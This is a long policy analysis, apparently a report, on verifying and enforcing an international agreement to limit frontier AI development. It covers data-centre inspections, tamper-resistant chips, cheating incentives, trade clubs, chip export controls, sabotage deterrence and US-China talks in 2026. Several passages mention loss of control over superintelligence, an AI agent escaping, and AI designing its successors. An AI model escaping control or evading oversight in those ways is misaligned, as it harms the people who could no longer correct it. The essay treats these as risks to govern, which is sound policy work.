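Satellites and electricity records could help find undeclared sites. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 60,000 at one site would need 42 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size has large power connections and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 might be very difficult. The draft's limit of 16 is far below what satellites can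 find, so domestic police and informers would have to find the smaller sites.

Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites. Racks of servers and heavy cooling equipment make a data centre easy to recognise from the inside. The draft allows up to 20 *challenge inspections* a year in each country, in which inspectors demand access to a site and the state would have to let them in within 24 hours of the council's decision.

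But the council would have to agree unanimously. As long as the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto complaints about biological weapons. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies and see all the data that the technical body collects. Blocking an inspection would also arouse suspicion. Negotiators could avoid the problem more directly by not letting a state vote on inspections of its own sites.

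### Finding out what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training a new model from *inference*, which means running a finished one. With 2025 methods, the chips in a cluster need to exchange far more data during training than during inference. Inspectors could therefore require a data centre that serves customers to use slower connections between its chips. They could also measure its electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of its operator's declared computations to see if the results match.

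Research on these methods is at an early stage. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will be needed at the data centres at first, and would require operators to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. They would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. That would make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but a rival would trust it less.

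Checking that nobody is training a new model is easier than checking that an existing model is doing nothing dangerous. An inspector might be able to tell that a data centre is running a finished model, but not whether the model is helping to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not yet contribute much to AI research. A year later, Amodei warned that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which suggests that their view is out of date. An agreement reached now would probably need closer monitoring of inference than the draft provides for.

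People are the main source of information on secret research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview many of them, watch for sudden job changes, and place auditors in organisations whose work was close to the limit. Whistleblowers could report to the technical body in confidence. These measures might expose a project with hundreds of staff, although the much larger Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years.

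### Chips that report their own use

Inspectors would have less to do if AI chips could provide proof of how they had been used. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a design that adds a small security processor to each chip. A sealed enclosure protects both and disables the device if someone tries to open it. The security processor could certify facts about the chip's work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the model or the data. It could also block forbidden work.

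No such system is ready for use between hostile states. Chip makers already sell security features that could serve as a starting point, but Aarne and Petrie think these were built for commercial use and would often be too weak. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a version able to withstand a competent government would take two to five years to develop, though a less secure one might take only months. They knew of no significant progress in the following year, so they would still expect development to take two to five years from late 2025. Replacing or adapting existing chips would take longer.

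Each country would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the countries develop it together and justify every choice to each other. If they don't trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own security processor. Both processors would check the same information, and the device would lock if their results differed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, using two processors might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

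Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one faulty device in a batch that contained 1,000 of them. Other checks would raise the overall chance of detection.

The hardware would shift some political disputes to who approves the rules that the chips enforce. If the rules expired unless all major powers renewed them, any one power could threaten to shut down everyone's chips. If one power could extend the old rules alone, it might do so to avoid stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie discuss a basic set of rules that would always permit ordinary uses, so that a failed negotiation would stop frontier development but hospitals and businesses could keep using their chips. They warn that this would be technically very difficult at first.

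### How quickly must others notice a violation?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show how faster detection makes cheating less attractive. Two states have an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out, and both start to race. The cheater's expected payoff is:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the cheater wins

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state keeps the agreement as long as this payoff is below 1.

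In the main example, the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, times the chance of winning. The state is better off keeping its promise if that chance is below 1/1.35, or about 74 percent. With an 80 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.08, so the state would cheat, but with a 60 percent chance it is worth only 0.81, so the state would keep its promise.

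The cheater's chance of winning depends on how long it can work before the other side notices. If the two sides are evenly matched and detection is immediate, that chance is about 50 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of undetected work adds 5 percentage points. In the main example, inspectors would then have nearly five months to discover the violation before cheating became worthwhile. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, they would have just over one month. Deterring a government that expects to gain a great deal from superintelligence therefore requires much stricter inspection than deterring one that mainly wants to keep what it has.

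A greater danger makes the agreement more stable. The inequality implies that a state would not cheat even if it were certain to win once the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 − 1/(value of winning), which is one third in the main example. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/(value of winning), but that does not follow from its own formula.)

The model understates the temptation to cheat because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe that destroys everyone. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose. If losing were worth 0.2, the expected payoff from cheating with a 70 percent chance of winning would rise from 0.945 to 0.999, almost enough to make cheating worthwhile. In the model, any violation also ends the agreement at once. Real governments would more likely argue about a missing chip delivery or a delayed inspection before giving up on the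 agreement.

The chips could be designed just to report violations or also to prevent them. If they only report, a state and its rival can both switch all their data centres to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapses, which could start a sudden and very dangerous race. If the chips also prevent violations, cheating is harder, but a state that managed it would have a larger advantage because its rival's chips would still be restricted. States might therefore hesitate to rely on hardware enforcement until they had tested it for years.

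The same calculation applies to joining an agreement. In the main example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning an open race would expect 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. Its rival could offer concessions, such as accepting a smaller share of the permitted chips, that raised the agreement's value to the leader by more than 8 percent. A leader that put the chance of catastrophe higher, at 20 percent, would need no concessions, because racing would be worth only 0.96.

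## How could states outside an agreement be brought in or held back?

A *non-party* is a state that has not joined an agreement, so the agreement does not bind it. It can still benefit if other states restrain their AI developers, because it faces less danger from foreign accidents while its own developers carry on as before. Economists call this *free riding*.

Suppose ten states are considering an agreement. Each state that restrains its developers makes all ten safer by an amount worth 1, while the freedom to develop AI without limits is worth 3 to any state that keeps it. Each state gets 3 if none of them restrains its developers and 10 if all of them do. But a state that stays out while the other nine join gets 12, with 9 from their restraint and 3 from its own freedom, so each state would prefer that the others join without it.

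The other nine can change this by closing their markets to outsiders, rewarding members, denying outsiders the chips they need, or threatening to sabotage outsiders' projects. The table shows the tenth state's payoffs, using invented sizes for each measure.

| Measure | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| Trade penalties that cost an outsider 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Rewards for members worth 3 | 13 | 12 |
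| Chip controls that cut the value of its freedom from 3 to 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Sabotage that has an 80 percent chance of destroying that value | 10 | 9.6 |

Each of these measures is enough to bring the tenth state in only because that state values its freedom so little. A state that free rides on a climate treaty saves money, but one that free rides on an AI treaty might also overtake the members. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might value its freedom at 30, and trade penalties of 4 and rewards of 3 would then not persuade it to join.

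### Trade penalties

*Climate Clubs*, a 2015 article by the economist William Nordhaus, models a group of states that all charge a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In the model, the only stable agreements without a tariff require very little of their members. Even a small tariff persuades most states to join if the carbon price is modest, but a high carbon price makes staying out more attractive, so a higher tariff is needed.

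Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a club for AI in which a new international organisation would certify states rather than companies. To qualify, a state would need laws that met common minimum standards and officials able to enforce them. The standards might, for example, require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs.

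Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and if a country falls short of them, American officials can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

An AI import ban would be harder to apply than a ban on an unsafe airline, because customs officers can't tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model. Nordhaus's proposed tariff avoids this difficulty by taxing all of an outsider's goods alike, but it also punishes exporters uninvolved in the dispute. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to adapt.

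Penalties also create a second free-rider problem, because they hurt the states that impose them. Each member would like the others to stop trading with an outsider while it keeps buying the outsider's cheap goods. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a state only after it has written the trade restrictions into its own law. A member that kept trading with outsiders could then lose its certification and face the same restrictions. But such a strict agreement would be harder to start, and if one large market left, others might drop their restrictions too.

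The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could still run a dangerous military project. It would also be weak unless the United States and China joined early. Without them, members would lose access to most of the best models, and many governments would find that worse than the danger from AI. Certification therefore looks better suited to bringing in smaller states once those two have agreed than to forcing either of them to join.

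### Rewards for members

Members could also share things that outsiders want. Scher and colleagues propose offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reserving economic sanctions for those that still refuse. Trager and colleagues propose sharing safe AI technology and letting states with few experts use international monitors to check their companies. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests letting members use advanced models over the internet without receiving copies of them.

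A reward has little effect if outsiders can get it anyway. A state that can download a good open-weight model has less reason to accept limits in return for access to a slightly better closed one. A state also has to believe the reward will last. In the table, rewards worth 3 bring the tenth state in. If that state saw a 50 percent chance that the supplier would cut it off, the rewards would be worth only 1.5 and it would stay out. Washington suspended access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, which gives governments reason to take that risk into account.

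Supplying chips instead of online access would reassure the recipient, because a foreign government cannot easily switch off hardware in someone else's data centre. But it would give the supplier less control over how the recipient used the chips. Monitored chips would ease this conflict if the recipient accepted the monitoring.

A state with a dangerous neighbour may value protection more than computing power. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that smaller states have accepted limits on weapons partly because a major power could protect them better than their own weapons would. A promise of protection could likewise persuade an American ally to give up a frontier AI project. It could not persuade China or the United States, because no other state is strong enough to protect either from the other.

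The United States tried sorting countries by their access to computing power in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Close partners had almost unrestricted access to advanced American chips, while China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes had none. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps on computing power. A company from one of these countries could obtain more than six times its country's cap if it met American conditions.

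This gave states a strong incentive to cooperate with the United States, but mainly on keeping technology away from its rivals. It did not reward a state for testing models or limiting their abilities. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### The November 2026 chip rule

The replacement is narrower but closes a large gap in the existing controls. American law already required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But those controls covered only shipments. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in South-East Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains.

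Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

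The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a moderately large model, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so regulators will have to watch for customers that spread their work across unconnected sites.

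The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers chips likely to be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists new licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates. Officials will consider how well the five countries enforce their own export controls and whether they cooperate with American investigators, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The department may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

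For those countries, the rule works much like a trade club in which one state sets all the conditions. It may already be changing behaviour. The Vanguard USA reports that, the week before the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. But the conditions Malaysia must meet concern China's access, so a data centre could meet all of them while training a dangerous model for an American customer.

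### Do chip controls buy time or set a trap?

China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China also has leverage, because American industry needs its minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. But Beijing also had reasons to wait. An economist quoted in that article thought new controls on rare earths would destroy the trade truce, and Xi avoided a public quarrel over chips when he met Trump three days after the announcement.

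Chip controls make it easier for the leading state to slow down because they slow its rival too, and Amodei's pacing plan depends on this. The rival also gives up less by agreeing not to train a frontier model if controls already keep it from getting enough chips to train one.

Whether China would see it that way depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. If it expects to make its own advanced chips within a few years, it would lose a great deal under an agreement that froze the present position. The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The concern is reasonable, although Nvidia has an obvious interest because it sells the chips. Controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips, and inspectors would find those harder to track than chips from Taiwan.

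The November rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, however carefully the customer tests its models, so no Chinese promise about AI safety would earn an exemption. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions, by contrast, spared outsiders that met its limits. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics). The Chinese government may see this as a plan to keep China permanently behind, and may see an American proposal for joint limits as part of that plan.

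Controls would be more useful for diplomacy if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for limits that both sides could verify. However, China could take the chips and then break its promise. Rented computing power would be a safer concession, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer, while chips cannot be recalled once sold. The November rule restricts rental, which closes a route around the controls but also makes this concession harder to offer. The claim that controls make Chinese leaders less willing to negotiate is plausible but unproven, because no direct evidence shows how they weigh these considerations.

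### Deterrence by sabotage

If incentives do not persuade a powerful state to join an agreement, and controls do not hold it back, its rivals might threaten to sabotage its AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger every state if it lost control. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, its rivals have reason to stop it either way. They might begin with cyberattacks on the project and, if those failed, bomb its data centres.

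MAIM is more like attacking another country's nuclear programme than like Cold War deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival finished building the AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a similar measure, which would let members disrupt an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence if diplomacy and sanctions failed.

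Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone (70 percent likely, in his judgement).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American development by at least six months (60 percent).
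- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and the last two depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. But they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt that all three will happen.

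Some critics doubt that states would detect a dangerous project in time. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft agreement, argues that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections are of months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs. Spies can also watch frontier developers fairly easily now, because most laboratories have weak security.

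Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, and its supporters advise against protecting them so heavily that rivals panic. But weak security also makes models easier to steal. A government that followed this advice might let rivals or criminals take its best model.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn of escalation, particularly if a state attacks too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that MAIM reduces it through a known series of escalating responses, starting with small acts of sabotage. That answer is incomplete, because a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate self-defence could make rivals quicker to attack, even if they might attack each other without one. AI data centres also serve ordinary businesses and armed forces, so the victim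 could mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Delaney mentions building them in remote places, away from other critical infrastructure, as one way to reduce that risk.

The RAND critics also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful project is worth 10, costs 2 to build and has a 70 percent chance of being destroyed. Trying is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, while giving up is worth 0. If an agreement offered the state something worth 2 for stopping, giving up would be better. The threat of sabotage may therefore work best alongside an agreement that makes stopping worthwhile.

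Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to continue, because that state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This defends MAIM as a way to slow a rival down rather than stop it.

Finally, critics say there is no clear red line that marks when a state has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems engineer their successors. They add that vague lines can also deter, since nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly which attack would bring a military response. But AI already helps to build its successors, and human involvement may shrink in small steps. A rival would have to pick one of those steps as its reason for attacking,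 and the leading state could plausibly say that nothing important had changed.

### Why non-proliferation is the usual pattern

Trade clubs and shared limits both require powerful states to accept rules for themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that powerful states rarely do so when a technology has great military value. Of the multilateral arrangements for such technologies, they find a strong precedent for only one, which they call "NPT+" after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, a few states keep the technology, agree on how to use it and stop others from getting it, while compensating those that go without.

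Powerful states like this arrangement because it protects their position. They can often impose it without everyone's consent, as the United States has done with its chip controls. Monitoring goods that cross a border is also easier than monitoring work inside a rival's laboratories. Cheating matters less too, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

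Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers agreed to stop developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The biological weapons treaty does not count, because its nuclear-armed members had a better deterrent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences that barely worked, and the United States withdrew when the technology began to look viable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to a counterexample, because battleships mattered a great deal at the time, but it limited the size of fleets, not the development of naval weapons.

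An agreement is still possible without a precedent, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible for AI. Non-proliferation reduces the number of states taking risks but leaves the leaders free to race each other. Reducing that number may be enough if AI becomes safer as developers learn to control it. But if each advance brings new dangers and a new reason to hurry, keeping other states out will not prevent a disaster in an American or Chinese laboratory.

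### The objection from states without frontier AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an arrangement like this divides the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and they think this is probably unavoidable. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years because it considers the treaty discriminatory, and governments without frontier developers could object to an AI club for the same reason.

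States outside the agreement would have good grounds to object. American and Chinese companies made most of the existing models above the MIRI draft's training cap. The draft would exempt those models, so the cap would preserve the companies' advantage while stopping latecomers from catching up. A government in Africa or South America would be giving up a future industry, under rules it had not written, in return for access that others could withdraw.

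Chip controls draw a similar complaint. Under the November rule, a company headquartered in the United States can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without the new licence if it meets reporting requirements, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes some sense for security, because American officials can supervise an American company more easily, but it also gives that company an advantage over local firms.

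Defenders of such clubs can answer that small countries would be unequal without them too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the huge cost of frontier AI already leaves small countries dependent on large ones, and those countries would also suffer from an accident they had no part in causing. This gives them good reason to want some agreement, but not necessarily one in which they have no vote.

Trager and colleagues propose giving seats on the certifying organisation's board to states without frontier AI. They also warn that powerful states may refuse to join unless they have extra influence, for instance through permanent seats or votes weighted by economic size. Such a compromise has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Negotiators would have to give the leading states enough power to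 keep them in the agreement while leaving other states enough that they have a reason to follow the rules.

Some states without frontier models have more bargaining power than they appear to. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates host data centres that frontier developers could use, and states in an agreement would need their help to track the world's chips. A country with few chips and a small market has much less to offer, and would depend mostly on larger states' willingness to share.

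## What have governments agreed so far?

No treaty limits how fast states may develop frontier AI, and none gives foreign inspectors access to a developer. The United States and China have promised to warn each other about AI incidents, but this doesn't restrict either of them. Other agreements include many more countries, but most are voluntary, and the main treaty deals more with human rights than with how developers build frontier models.

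### The September agreement

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, led to new consultation channels of uncertain promise, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). The two governments had held one earlier official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, and had published separate accounts of it.

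Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders sat down, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*. China published its own list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh item establishes a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", sets the next exchange for November and provides for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". (The eighth is the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo.)

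The White House announced the same channel and dialogue, with the next high-level exchange due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The main difference is that the American account calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese list does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, name the agencies that would run the channel, or include a promise to slow development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

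US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider agenda for future talks, which could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Exchanging practices is a much weaker commitment than a common testing standard, because each government can keep its own tests.

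### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day, he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

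China's official account is more cautious. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces it from the state news agency Xinhua. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account does not mention guardrails or the incident channel.

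The table separates what the governments have put in writing from what officials have only said.

| Subject | In written official accounts | In officials' remarks | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes, from both governments in September | Bessent expects talks on testing | Who leads it, what it should produce |
| Incident channel | Yes, from both governments in September | Bessent says it is for serious incidents | Which incidents count, who answers, how quickly |
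| Human control of AI | In China's November account, as Xi's proposal | Bessent expects talks on human judgement | What control requires |
| Humans in military decisions | No | Bessent says the leaders agreed on it | Which decisions |
| "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Not in China's account | Trump says the leaders agreed on them | Content, date and legal form |
| Slower development | No | No | Everything |

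VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

Headlines announcing an agreement on guardrails therefore overstated what happened. As Trump described it, the two leaders agreed only that some rules would be good. His account could be true despite China's silence, because governments often leave unfinished business out of official statements, and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with some kind of guardrails. But China has not publicly committed to anything, and it could say so if the US later accused it of breaking a promise.

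### Is the channel working?

By early December neither government had publicly announced that the incident channel was open. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* said the details should follow within days. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

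The two sides still have to decide who would staff the channel. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that it would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Engineers could handle most accidents between themselves, but they would need a way to reach a president within minutes.

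A useful warning may reveal secrets. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to describe a weakness in an American laboratory's security or a capability that a Chinese company has not made public. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

Political disputes can easily interrupt military contact between the United States and China. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel that stopped working whenever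 relations deteriorated would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries have improved. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on maritime safety met in Shanghai later that month. But the two militaries had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, which they had promised in September to conclude as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. The two militaries have decades of practice at such talks and have still spent more than two months on the memorandum, so a delay in setting up an entirely new AI channel is not surprising.

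### What each government wants

Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good". Xi sounded more cautious and asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, but in September Beijing had rejected American calls to slow AI development, as Rao reported. Trump has never agreed to slow down either.

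China and the United States disagree more clearly over who should write international rules. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" in September and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Trump prefers to deal with Xi directly. At the 20 November press conference where he announced joint guardrails, he described the United States and China as the only leading players, with America ahead, and said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

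Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. The chip rule that the United States announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting fits his interpretation. China could accept such an arrangement more easily for accident warnings, which don't affect who leads, than for limits on development.

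### Miami in December

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies. According to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), the summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort the Trump family owns. Both leaders said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits.

The G20 is unlikely to produce limits on AI. The United States has replaced the group's many working groups with four, on growth and deregulation, energy, innovation and trade. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the American agenda emphasises using AI to raise productivity and preventing "fragmented global tech regulations" from holding companies back. European governments are likely to defend stricter rules, while developing countries want better access to chips and data centres. The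 United States has also excluded South Africa, which will make a joint declaration harder. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the summit would mainly be a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

Progress on AI is therefore more likely in the meeting between Trump and Xi. They will also have trade to discuss, because their tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A trade dispute could push AI off the agenda, but if the two leaders achieve little elsewhere, a working incident channel might be an easy success to announce.

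### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is open to countries outside Europe. The signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, but China took no part in the negotiations.

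A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, before it is obliged to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five states ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Governments have been much quicker to sign than to ratify. The United States signed under Biden but is unlikely to ratify while Trump is president, because he opposes "globalist regulation".

States that ratify the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. Each state can either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take other measures to address the risks. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Members report their progress to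 a conference of the parties, which cannot fine them.

Research and development are also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test whose agents broke into a health portal might therefore fall within the convention, but ordinary training of a frontier model probably would not. The convention can narrow differences in how governments use AI on their own citizens, but it does little about differences in how they regulate frontier developers, because a permissive state could ratify it without passing a law on frontier models.

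### The United Nations

Every UN member can take part in the two AI bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports must not prescribe policies, and military AI is outside their mandate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments and others discuss the panel's findings and compare their approaches. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

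Neither body can bind a state. The panel could still matter, because in Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause depends on both states taking the danger seriously. The UN's panel on climate change is a mixed precedent. It published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

The AI panel also lacks the support of the United States, which has the most advanced developers. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Asia Times reports that China has meanwhile formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. These may give developing countries more influence over AI, but they don't limit Chinese laboratories.

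### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below agreed thresholds.

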